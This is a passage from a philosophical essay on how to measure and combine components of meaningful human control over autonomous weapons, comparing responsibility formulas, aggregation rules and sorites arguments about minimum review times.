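They add a second quality, receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. For example, a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old rob different shops, and either would have stopped on noticing a security camera. The two react equally well, but the adolescent grasps fewer moral reasons, and less consistently, and so is less responsible. Reduced receptivity excuses a person less if their own past choices caused it. By the same logic, an officer's habit of approving strikes without reading the file would not be much of an excuse.

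Coates and Swenson point out that Fischer and Ravizza themselves treat responsibility as a threshold and allow only blame to come in degrees. A defender of binary control can therefore reply that Marcia and Thomas were both in control and Thomas is simply more to blame. The airport example cannot settle the matter because Thomas also has a worse motive, but a military example can hold the motives fixed. Suppose two officers equally want to avoid killing civilians, and each approves a strike on a school bus. One would have refused if the image had been slightly sharper, the other only if a colleague had shouted a warning. If the first officer is more responsible for the deaths, the extra responsiveness matters morally even though both officers are above the minimum. That is evidence against treating control as a threshold, at least for people who share the judgement about the officers.

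This scale is rough, however. Coates and Swenson say that judgements of similarity between possible situations must be holistic, so these judgements allow comparisons but do not produce numbers. Coates and Swenson also give no rule for combining the ability to recognise reasons with the ability to act on them. They do not say, for example, whether an officer who notices everything but cannot bring themselves to contradict a machine is more or less responsive than one who would readily contradict it but notices little.

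### How close a factor is to being decisive

Two groups of researchers have produced actual numbers, although neither set out to define meaningful human control. The simpler measure comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. They start from a definition on which something either is a cause of an outcome or is not, and add a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

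Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. A factor that is not a cause scores 0.

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, for example, five voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6 to 5, before any of the others became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six is already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five voters on the losing side did not cause the victory and score 0. Halpern (2014) uses the same example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* to show that an all-or-nothing notion of cause can support a graded notion of responsibility.

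The measure applies well to chains of approval. Suppose three officers review a strike and all approve it. If the strike needs all three approvals, any one of them could have stopped it, and each scores 1. If one approval is enough, the other two officers would have to refuse before the third became decisive, so k is 2 and each scores 1/3. An army that wants each reviewer to matter should therefore require unanimity. Sharkey's levels do not support this conclusion, because both arrangements are at level 3.

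But the measure does not depend on what the person knows. The officer in the approval case scores 1 because refusing would have prevented the strike, and would still score 1 with the screen switched off. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate quantity, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the agent thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

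Suppose an officer approves a strike that kills a family, having believed there was a 5 per cent chance that civilians were in the building. If the officer's approval was decisive, the degree of blame for the deaths is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the officer should have known that the software gets one building in five wrong, a prosecutor could argue for 0.2. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing of a side effect described in the medical literature. The formula does not determine which beliefs to use, which is a legal and moral question.

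The score also depends on how someone models the situation. In the no-recall case, the watching commander scores 0 if the model contains no way of stopping the weapon. If the model instead includes a broken recall link, the commander scores 1/2, because one change, repairing the link, would make their inaction decisive, even though in reality they are just as helpless. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to exclude unreasonable possibilities, which could bring the score back to 0, but the modeller would have to decide that a working link is an unreasonable possibility.

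Chockler and Halpern acknowledge other limits of their measure of responsibility. A single voter who decides an election by 1 vote to 0 scores 1, and so does each majority voter in a result of 100 to 99, although those voters may feel less responsible. The measure also leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

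### How much the human adds to the machine

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a measure intended for engineers, with autonomous weapons as the main example. Douer and Meyer found measures of the 1/(k + 1) form of limited use because they are calculated in retrospect, for one known outcome. A designer needs to know how much the human will contribute on average, over many future cases that nobody can predict exactly.

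Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. For an outcome Z with several possible values, each with probability p, the entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The general formula for the human's share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | everything the automation sensed, inferred and selected) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the automation did. Douer and Meyer attribute all of it to the human. For a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and then leaves the decision to an operator, the formula reduces to Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y)/H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification and Z is whether the weapon engages. If the operator always follows the machine, Y determines Z and the score is 0. If the operator's decisions are unrelated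 to the machine's classification, the score is 1.

Douer and Meyer calculated scores for an ideal operator who has some independent information, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines that information with the machine's advice in the best way. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity, on their measure, is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20 per cent, and when it is more than three times the human's, the share is close to zero. The share is between 40 and 60 per cent when the two have equally high sensitivity, and rises to between 60 and 80 per cent when they have equally low sensitivity, because the machine's advice is then of little use.

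These results led Douer and Meyer to call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". An operator may have the final word on every engagement and still change very little. They also found that an operator who must approve each engagement may have the same score as one who can only veto it, because the information flows in the same way. Sharkey treats these as different levels. The disagreement is mostly about time, which is central to Sharkey's account but missing from their model. The model also assumes that the system behaves stably and that the operator makes the best use of the information, so it does not fit the approval case well, where the officer has 20 seconds. In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer calculated the share from what people actually did.

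A small example shows what the formula rewards. Suppose that a machine recommends a strike in half of all cases, and that an officer reverses its recommendation at random 10 per cent of the time, without looking at the target. The officer cancels as many strikes as they add, so the weapon still strikes in half the cases and H(Z) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome matches it with probability 0.9 and differs from it with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is:

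−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

The officer's share is therefore about 0.47. If the officer reverses only 1 per cent of recommendations, the share falls to 0.014 + 0.066, or about 0.08. An officer who ignored the machine and decided each case by tossing a coin would get the maximum score of 1.

If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, whether it recommends a strike or advises against one, a careful officer who corrects every mistake and changes nothing else makes only correct decisions but scores 0.08. The officer who reverses 10 per cent at random makes the wrong decision in about 11 per cent of cases but scores 0.47. The score is higher when decisions are more independent of the machine, whether that independence comes from good judgement or chance.

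Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that their operator is rational by assumption and does not behave randomly, and that they measure causal responsibility, which they treat as only one requirement of meaningful control. But the careful officer still scores low because the machine is seldom wrong. If the machine never made a mistake, the officer would have no reason to intervene and would score 0, despite being ready to stop any unlawful strike. The formula measures how much influence people exercise, whereas Coates and Swenson's test concerns what people would do if they had a reason to intervene. The second seems more important for a safeguard that is rarely needed, such as a veto over an accurate weapon.

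Maximizing the human's share under the formula would also be a poor design goal. Douer and Meyer prove that, for their ideal operator, the human's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from non-targets. A manufacturer could therefore raise the share by fitting a worse sensor. A large difference between the human's and the machine's priorities also raises it. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share was below 10 per cent if the two weighed errors similarly, but 40 to 50 per cent if their thresholds for calling something a target differed by a factor of more than ten. The share would be much the same whether an officer was far more worried than the programmers about killing civilians, which might be a real safeguard, or far less worried.

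### The test cases on three scales

Applying the scales to the four cases gives results that are hard to reconcile.

| Case | Sharkey's level | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Human share (Douer and Meyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval case | 3 | 1 | Near 0 if the officer almost always agrees |
| Area case | 5 for single strikes | 1, because there would be no strikes without the launch | 0 for single strikes |
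| No-recall case | None fits the watching commander | 0, or 1/2 if the model includes a broken recall link | 0 |
| No-authority case | 4 by equipment, 5 in practice | 1 | 0 if the operator always obeys |

The two formulas disagree most in the no-authority case. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the operator the maximum score, because the button works and pressing it would be decisive. Douer and Meyer's formula gives a score of zero, because an operator who never disobeys never changes the outcome. Their paper calls this position a double bind, in which people have a duty to control a process but no authority to do so. Both results are correct for what they measure, since the first formula measures whether the operator's action could have changed the outcome and the second measures whether it ever does.

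Single scales are still useful, and they work best when most things stay the same and one thing changes. If an air force is deciding whether the same officers, with the same screens and the same time, should approve each strike or only be able to veto it, Sharkey's levels give a clear answer and a plausible reason for it. If a navy plans to buy a better classifier for an existing ship, Douer and Meyer's model can predict that the operator will soon contribute almost nothing. The navy could then give the operator a separate source of information, or stop treating the operator as responsible for the results. Douer and Meyer especially value this second use because it may protect people from blame for accidents they could hardly have prevented. Exact inputs are often unnecessary, since a rough ratio of human to machine ability is enough to narrow down the answer.

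Cases that differ in kind are hard to rank on a single scale. The approval case ranks above the area case on Sharkey's levels, equal to it on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and arguably below it for someone who gives priority to a commander's plans. More careful measurement would not resolve this disagreement, because the officer's say over each strike and the commander's knowledge of the area are different things.

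A single score also doesn't show what needs fixing. Douer and Meyer's formula gives 0 to both the commander in the no-recall case and an obedient operator in the no-authority case. Building a recall link could help the commander, but the operator already has a working button, so only a change in the orders would help there.

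## Accounts with several dimensions, and whether one can make up for another

An alternative to a single score is to score each component of control separately. Each case then has three scores, which raises the question of whether to combine them and, if so, how.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, lists several things that such scales might measure: whether a person can understand the system, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. An officer may monitor a swarm of drones closely without understanding why it has turned north, and the engineer who does understand may be off duty.

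Philosophers call a concept multidimensional if whether and how far it applies to something depends on several dimensions. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of democracy, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties, independent courts and more. Sometimes it is enough to compare cases on each dimension separately, for example by saying that one country has fairer elections and another has more independent courts. But a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control requires an overall verdict on each case, so it needs a rule for combining the three scores into one answer.

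### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose that each component has a score from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Write *c* for the causal score, *e* for the epistemic score and *n* for the normative score. There are four simple rules:

- A weighted average gives each component a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the total w₁c + w₂e + w₃n. This is full compensation, because a gain on one component offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate, however low the second one falls.
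- A product multiplies the scores, c × e × n. Doubling one score still makes up for halving another, but a zero anywhere gives zero.
- The lowest score treats control as only as good as its weakest component, so improving any other component changes nothing.
- Separate minimums require each component to reach its own minimum. The result is a pass or a fail, and there is no total.

The scores in the next table are invented to show how the rules work. The average uses equal weights, and the last column applies a minimum of 0.3 to every component.

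| Case | Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Average | Product | Lowest score | Separate minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval case | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.056 | 0.2 | Fails |
| Area case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.320 | 0.5 | Passes |
| No-recall case | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| No-authority case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.064 | 0.1 | Fails |

If the pass mark for the average is 0.5, the area, no-recall and no-authority cases all pass. Only the officer in the approval case fails, even though that officer can stop a strike and the no-recall commander has no effect on the attack. The commander's normative score of 0.6 is generous, since it gives credit for rank and duty when there is nothing left to decide. A score of 0.2 would lower the average to 0.40, and the commander would fail, but only because a second score was low. Any normative score of 0.5 or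 more would be enough to pass.

Different weights can fix these particular results. With 0.35 for the causal component, 0.20 for the epistemic and 0.45 for the normative, only the area case reaches 0.5. But no set of weights excludes everyone with a zero when the pass mark is 0.5. A person with a zero on one component and full marks on the others scores 1 minus the weight of that component. This is below 0.5 only if the weight is above 0.5, and only one component can have a weight that high. Raising the pass mark to 0.7 with equal weights does exclude everyone with a zero, but then someone with scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 passes while someone with 0.65 on all three fails.

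The product and the lowest score both put the no-recall case at zero, but they rank the next two cases differently. The product gives the no-authority operator slightly more control than the approving officer, because the operator's two high scores raise it. The lowest score gives the officer more control, since the officer's is 0.2 and the operator's is 0.1.

With separate minimums, only the area case passes, and the minimum a person misses shows what needs fixing. But this rule is somewhat rigid, since a person with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 passes while one with 0.29, 1 and 1 fails. That result is hard to defend if the scores are at all uncertain.

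Engineers sometimes mix these rules. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes an overall score for how closely a robot's joints and motors match human performance. If the score were a simple average, a robot that handles objects superbly but cannot walk could still score high. For a mobility aid that has to climb stairs, the paper suggests requiring a minimum score of between 0.6 and 0.8 on each critical task before any averaging, or else multiplying by the critical scores so that one failure brings the total to zero. Control over weapons could be assessed the same way, with strength on one dimension making up for weakness on another only for people who have reached every minimum.

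### What happens when the scale changes

All of this arithmetic assumes that the numbers are meaningful. A person with an epistemic score of 0.8 presumably understands more than someone with 0.2, but nobody has a unit for understanding, and it is unclear whether the first person understands four times as much.

Suppose a second assessor ranks people's understanding in the same order as the first, but squares all the epistemic scores. The officer in the approval case goes from 0.2 to 0.04, the area commander and the no-authority operator go from 0.8 to 0.64, and the no-recall commander stays at 1. The no-authority operator's average then falls from 0.57 to 0.51, below the no-recall commander's 0.53. So an arbitrary choice of scale determines which of them has more control according to the average.

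The other totals have the same weakness. After squaring, the lowest score in the approval case is 0.04, so that case drops below the no-authority case. The product happens to rank the four cases as before. But taking square roots of the epistemic scores, which also preserves their order, would raise the product to 0.125 in the approval case and only 0.072 in the no-authority case, reversing the ranking of those two.

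Setting a separate minimum for each component gives the same results after any such change, as long as the minimum is rescaled too. If the least acceptable level of understanding was 0.3, squaring the scale makes it 0.09, and the same people reach it. Applying the rule requires only ranking the levels of each component and marking one as the minimum, without comparing an amount of understanding with an amount of influence.

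D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explain what kinds of scale the other rules require. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences can also be compared, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another. A weighted sum makes sense if the components are on interval scales and their units are comparable, so that an officer's gain in understanding can be called as large as their loss of influence, for example. If the components are on ratio scales and their units are not comparable, a theorem by Tsui and Weymark shows that the only possible rules are weighted products, in which each score is raised to some power before the scores are multiplied. The theorem assumes that no score is negative, that a case with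 higher scores on every component ranks higher overall, and that tiny changes in the scores cannot cause a jump in the ranking.

This makes multiplying the components a natural choice for anyone who thinks each one has a real zero and meaningful ratios. The causal component has a clear zero, since a person may make no difference at all to whether, when and whom the weapon strikes. It is less clear that the components have meaningful ratios, especially understanding and authority.

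If the scores carry only an order, and nothing can be compared across components, the situation is worse. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining the preference orderings of several voters satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put dimensions in the place of voters. Apart from the limits on what the scores mean, the conditions are that:

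- the rule works for every possible combination of scores;
- it gives a complete and consistent ranking of the cases;
- a case that is higher on every component is higher overall;
- the comparison between two cases depends only on the scores of those two.

With three or more cases to rank, the only rules left are those that rank one case above another whenever a single chosen component does. If that component were the causal one, the no-authority operator, who scores 0.8 on it, would have more control than the area commander, who scores 0.5, and their orders would be irrelevant.

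Measuring some components more precisely does not avoid the problem, given the assumptions of a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that Hedden and Nebel discuss. The theorem covers components measured on different types of scale, such as influence on a ratio scale and understanding and authority on ordinal scales. It assumes that components on different types of scale cannot be compared with each other, that re-expressing a component on another equally good scale never changes the ranking, and that tiny changes in the scores never cause a jump. Together with conditions much like Arrow's, these assumptions imply that one group of components sharing a type of scale settles the whole ranking, and the others do not even break ties. This result is absurd for control, because if understanding never affects how much control a person has, it is hard to see why anyone would call it a component.

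Hedden and Nebel therefore look for a condition to give up. One candidate is the ban on jumps. Without it, one component can take strict priority over another, so that epistemic scores matter only when causal scores are tied. But then an officer with a causal score of 0.71 who understands nothing has more control than one with 0.70 who understands everything. Hedden and Nebel consider such strict priority extreme for many concepts.

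Another candidate is the demand for a complete ranking. One could say that a person has more control than another only if they score at least as high on every component and higher on some. This rule makes no arbitrary comparisons, but it rarely ranks one person above another. It ranks none of the six pairs that can be formed from the four test cases, because in every pair each person scores higher than the other on at least one component.

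They reject the condition about re-expressing the scores because it treats two different changes as the same. A missile whose weight is restated from 5 kilograms to 11 pounds has not changed, but one whose weight goes from 5 to 11 kilograms has become heavier. Numbers without units don't show which kind of change has occurred, so they recommend working with quantities that include their units. Squaring the epistemic scores is harmless relabelling if everyone knows that the new 0.04 describes the same ignorance as the old 0.2, and the weights can then be adjusted to match. It is a substantive mistake if an assessor reads 0.04 as a score on the original scale, where it would mean less understanding than 0.2.

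The theorems show that the average of three scores is meaningless until somebody has said what each score stands for and how much influence a given amount of understanding is worth, not that overall control is a meaningless idea. Hedden and Nebel do not supply such an exchange rate for any concept, and they allow that there may be no definite fact about which one is right. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest treating this as vagueness. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions, definitely false if it holds under none, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose the admissible ways are the equal-weight average, the product and the lowest score. On the original scores, the area commander then definitely has the most control. Whether the approving officer has more than the no-recall commander is indeterminate, because the commander has the higher average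 but the officer ranks higher on the other two measures.

### A scoring model for cyber weapons

These problems arise in the weighted total that Nayak and colleagues use for software weapons, which combines scores for understanding, prediction, override, time and audit. They define the ends of each scale and the middle of some. Override is 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may not be available, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Prediction is 0 if the state cannot tell what the weapon will select and 1 if it can list the targets in advance.

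These anchors describe what an assessor should look for, and they seem to work. Three separate instances of a language model scored twelve cases from the anchors and short summaries, and their scores agreed closely. The anchors are less useful for setting the distances between levels. Going from no abort path to an unreliable one counts as much as going from an unreliable one to a reliable one, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

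Nayak and colleagues give override the largest weight, 0.30, because the EU's AI Act and Red Cross guidance both treat the ability to stop a system as a main difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. They also cite a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, industry and non-governmental organisations most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as values for deploying autonomous weapons. They note that this shows people care about these values, but not how much each should count. They found no published survey of relative weights and describe a panel of 8 to 15 experts that could supply them but has not yet met.

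The pass mark comes from an imaginary borderline weapon. Its override score is 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Its other four scores all equal π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. The pass mark is this weapon's weighted total:

pass mark = (1 − 0.30) × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Nayak and colleagues set R at 15 and note that no court has adopted this figure. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For targets that are certainly civilian, it is 0.98.

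It makes sense to require more control when civilians are more likely to be hit. But the formula does this by setting a score for understanding equal to a probability, and a score for override equal to a number derived from a ratio of advantage to harm. These are different kinds of quantity, and lying between 0 and 1 does not make them comparable. It is unclear why an 85 per cent chance that a target is civilian should require an understanding score of 0.85 rather than 0.6 or 0.99.

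Some results do not depend on this. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and the 2017 NotPetya attack. The totals ran from 0.19 to 0.66. When π was 0.85, each operation also scored below the borderline weapon on all five dimensions, so no choice of weights could make it pass, nor could any rescaling applied equally to it and the borderline weapon.

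The result for the one system that passed is less secure. The system is a hypothetical defensive program with a legal review, a kill switch and logged actions. Nayak and colleagues scored it 0.91, which is high enough for targets up to 90 per cent likely to be civilian. The scores from the three language-model raters were between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail at the 0.875 mark. Nayak and colleagues accept that their model identifies poor control more reliably than good control.

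They also state that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". This is true in the sense that lowering a score never raises the total, but high scores on some dimensions can still make up for low scores on others. Suppose a weapon's owner understands and predicts it perfectly and can audit it fully afterwards, but nobody can abort it and it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Its total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.60, which clears the pass mark whenever the targets are no more than about 45 per cent likely to be civilian. This is the no-recall case in software, and it passes on the total alone for much the same reason. It would fail the separate minimums that Nayak and colleagues require on each dimension, because its override score of 0 is far below the borderline weapon's 0.93.

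### Four properties that must all be present

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties meant to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something engineers can use, with automated cars and hiring software as examples. They do not combine the properties into a total.

The system should operate only within an explicit domain of use, which defines both where it can work and where it ought to work. A hammer can injure someone, for instance, but that is not a proper use of it. For a radar-hunting weapon, the domain might be a stretch of desert with no civilians.

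People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. A crash becomes likely if the driver thinks the car is in charge but its designers assumed the driver would be.

The relevant people should have the ability and the authority to control the system. Explicit links should connect what the system does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility, so that an investigator can trace an outcome back to those decisions.

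Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that each of the four properties comes in degrees, and that improving any of them brings more meaningful human control. They also believe that a system completely lacking one of them is not under meaningful human control, and that having all four does not guarantee it. How much of each is enough has to be worked out by studying the situation in detail. Their account resembles multiplying scores for the properties, because a zero on any one means there is no meaningful human control, but they do not specify how much improvement in understanding would offset a given loss of ability.

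A veto that applies only when a component is completely absent will rarely apply, because components are rarely completely absent. In the invented scores, the only zero is the causal score in the no-recall case. The no-authority operator scores 0.1 on the normative component, perhaps because they could in principle complain, and so escapes the veto. Anyone drafting such a rule would have to say how weak a component must be to count as missing.

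The property about ability and authority contains a stricter idea, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work by Flemisch and others on human-machine systems. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. In the no-authority case, the operator can stop the weapon but lacks the authority to do so, so the army should not hold them responsible for letting it continue. In the approval case, the officer has the authority to approve the strike but little ability to judge it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a manager has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

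This idea conflicts with averaging the scores. Suppose an army responds to criticism of the approval case by giving the officer wider formal powers and full responsibility for every strike, but no better information. If that raises the normative score from 0.4 to 0.7, the average rises from 0.43 to 0.53 and the officer now passes. By the standard of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the army has made things worse, because it has widened the gap between what the officer must answer for and what the officer can judge.

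A study can also measure several properties without adding them up. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, turns properties of systems under meaningful human control into survey questions and measures of behaviour. It then fits a separate statistical model to each answer. Unlike a total, such results can show a designer which aspect of control a change has affected.

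### Can one component make up for another?

The area case is the best argument for compensation. The commander cannot review individual strikes, but the area is uninhabited and the weapon flies for only half an hour. Live supervision is valuable because things change after launch, such as when a bus drives in or a radar crew parks beside a school. Less can change in a smaller area or during a shorter flight, so there is less for a supervisor to catch.

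Much official advice relies on this reasoning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) recommends regulating autonomous weapons through a combination of requirements for supervision and deactivation and limits on the type of target, the situations of use, and the duration, area and scale of use. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reports that Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise distinguish "boxed" autonomy, in which a human confines the weapon to set limits, from "supervised" autonomy, in which humans monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary. In their scheme, the kind of human control required depends on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks.

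Armed forces have long depended on limits set in advance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites anti-radar weapons, anti-tank weapons and long-range anti-ship missiles, which select their final targets within parameters that designers or operators have already chosen. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the older example of an expert archer who senses the wind, waits for a lull and then shoots. The archer has meaningful control even though no one can call an arrow back, whereas a novice who shoots rashly at the same target does not. Devitt adds that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what might happen in the meantime. The archer's skill and the arrow's short flight make up for the inability to recall it.

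Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for a military readership, takes the opposite view and says that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control in use. A good reason for this view is that a planner who marks out an area on Monday cannot respond to refugees who camp there on Thursday, however carefully the planner studied the map. The objection is much weaker when the weapon flies within minutes of the decision, so part of the disagreement is about how old a judgement can be before it stops counting as control over the attack.

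If limits on area and time make up for a lack of supervision, anyone who relaxes those limits has to put something else in their place. A commander who was justified in launching a weapon without live supervision over a desert cannot use that launch to justify sending the same weapon to a city. In 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where such weapons operate and what they attack, and linked it to concerns about losing human control.

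It is much harder to see how knowledge could make up for having no influence. Knowledge contributes to control by guiding what a person does. A commander who learns that the building is a hospital can divert the missile, but if nobody can divert it, learning this does not change the attack. More detail, such as the number of wards and the names of the patients, would not give the commander any more control. The average treats knowledge and influence as substitutes, but knowledge adds to control only when the person has some influence to use it with.

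Informed observers may rarely be powerless, since they could radio the pilot, warn the hospital or call a superior. But an observer who can do any of these has a causal score above zero, so theirs is no longer the no-recall case. They might also report what they saw and so prevent the next mistaken attack, which gives them some control over that attack but none over this one.

A subtler reply is that if the attack serves the commander's aims and they endorse every detail, perhaps it is under their control in the sense that it fits their reasons. But it fits this commander's reasons only by coincidence, because the missile would have followed the same path if they had objected. The people who launched the attack may have had control over it, but the watching commander did not, even if they were glad of it.

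The same point applies to a lesser extent when influence is small but not zero. Suppose a second person has the same normative score as the area commander but a causal score of only 0.05. Raising both people's epistemic scores from 0.8 to 1 increases the average by about 0.07 for each, but it increases the product by 0.08 for the area commander and 0.008 for the second person. The product seems more accurate here, because extra knowledge is worth less to someone who can hardly use it.

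The area case does not contradict this, since the commander there has real influence. They decide whether the weapon flies, where and for how long, which is why their causal score is 0.5 and not 0. They make up for the missing supervision mostly by exercising influence in another way, setting tight limits before launch, and also through the foresight that those limits make possible. This also explains an apparent contradiction in a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's summary says that controls are necessary on the weapon's design, its environment and the user's interaction with it, yet also says that control measures can "compensate for the unpredictability" of the weapon. Both can be true if every kind of control has to be present to some extent and a tighter limit on one allows a looser limit on another.

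That position requires a minimum for each component and allows trade-offs above it. The trade-offs still face the scale problem, so an army that wanted to calculate them would have to decide how much warning time is worth a square kilometre of desert. Setting minimums requires less, because two governments without a shared unit for measuring understanding could still agree that an officer who sees only a recommendation and a countdown understands too little, and that no amount of formal authority makes up for that.

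## Whether a matter of degree can have a required minimum

An old form of argument gives some reason to think that the scale for each component of control has no minimum for negotiators to find. Governments that want such a minimum may assume that one exists.

### The argument from one-second steps

The components of control vary smoothly, since an officer can have slightly more or less time, information or influence. A tiny change in any of them cannot make acceptable killing unacceptable. A threshold would be a point at which a tiny change did that, so no point on the scale is the threshold.

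Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original example was a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time and never seems to stop being a heap. The approval case provides a military version. Keep the officer, the screen and the targets the same, and change only the time for reviewing each strike. Suppose that ten minutes, or 600 seconds, is enough, and write E(n) for "n seconds of review is enough":

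- E(600) is true.
- For every n from 1 to 600, if E(n) is true, then E(n − 1) is true.
- Therefore E(0) is true.

After 580 steps the argument has approved the officer with 20 seconds, and after 600 it has approved one with no time at all.

The premise about steps also works in the other direction. If zero seconds is not enough, and one more second never makes the difference, then ten minutes is not enough either. Anyone who believes that ten minutes is enough and zero seconds is not must therefore reject the premise. It is hard to explain what is wrong with it, because each of its 600 instances looks true.

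Losing one second of review can matter when the review is already short. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recommended target is really a family home, and that the officer's chance of missing the signs of this halves with every 30 seconds of review. After ten minutes the chance is about one in a million, and losing a second hardly affects it. After 20 seconds it is 63 per cent, and losing a second raises it to 64.5 per cent, or about 15 more missed mistakes in every thousand such cases. This makes the one-second premise less obvious, but it does not defeat the argument, which can be rebuilt in steps of a millisecond.

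Not all the components of control vary smoothly, either. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) note in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If a missile is 15 seconds from its target, increasing the delay from 14 seconds to 16 removes the operator's chance to save the people there by aborting the strike.

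The words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" may also exaggerate the difference at the boundary. If 60 seconds is barely enough and 59 is barely too little, an officer who takes 59 acts only slightly worse than one who takes 60, even though the missing second makes the attack unacceptable. A threshold is easier to believe in if one second doesn't have to make a large moral difference, but this doesn't help anyone locate the threshold.

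### Unknown, indeterminate and agreed boundaries

Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that words like "enough" have exact boundaries that nobody can know, because knowledge requires a margin for error. On this view, 143 seconds might be enough and 142 too little. Someone who correctly judged that 143 seconds was enough would have wrongly judged the same about 142, so they were right partly by luck.

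This view keeps ordinary logic intact, since the premise about steps is false at one point. But it is hard to believe that anything about how people use the word "enough" picks out 143 rather than 142. The view also gives a drafter little help, because a law that required enough time and said nothing more would punish people for falling below a minimum they could not know. It does give a cautious commander a reason to stay well above any time that might be too short.

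A more common view is that the boundary is indeterminate. The cases at both ends are clear, but between them is a zone where no fact settles whether the officer has enough time. Every reasonable way of making "enough" precise puts a boundary at some particular second, so it is true that there is a boundary. But different ways put it at different seconds, so it is not true of any particular second that the boundary is there. On this view, the premise about steps is false, even though nobody can point to the step that fails.

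Control over weapons seems to vary by degree between two extremes. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes a range from a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does to a poorly trained, uninformed person who pushes a button whenever a red light goes on. Crootof calls the grey area between them wide and gives the example of cyber defence, where waiting for a human to approve every action could itself be dangerous.

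Crootof also points out that the law of weapons already uses terms like this. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury. Both rules are clear at the extremes, but people can disagree in good faith about cases in the middle. For example, when campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

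The edges of the zone are also vague, so a critic can ask which second is the first inside it and restart the argument. This is a serious problem for a theory of vagueness but a smaller one for a court, which only has to recognise that the case before it is clear.

People can also set the boundary by convention, as they do with speed limits and the age of majority. Maturity develops gradually, but testing every young person for it would be slow and open to abuse, and shopkeepers and courts need a figure they can check. An age of 17 or 19 might have served these purposes as well as 18, but 5 or 40 would not. An army could use the same reasoning to defend a rule requiring two minutes of review for each strike.

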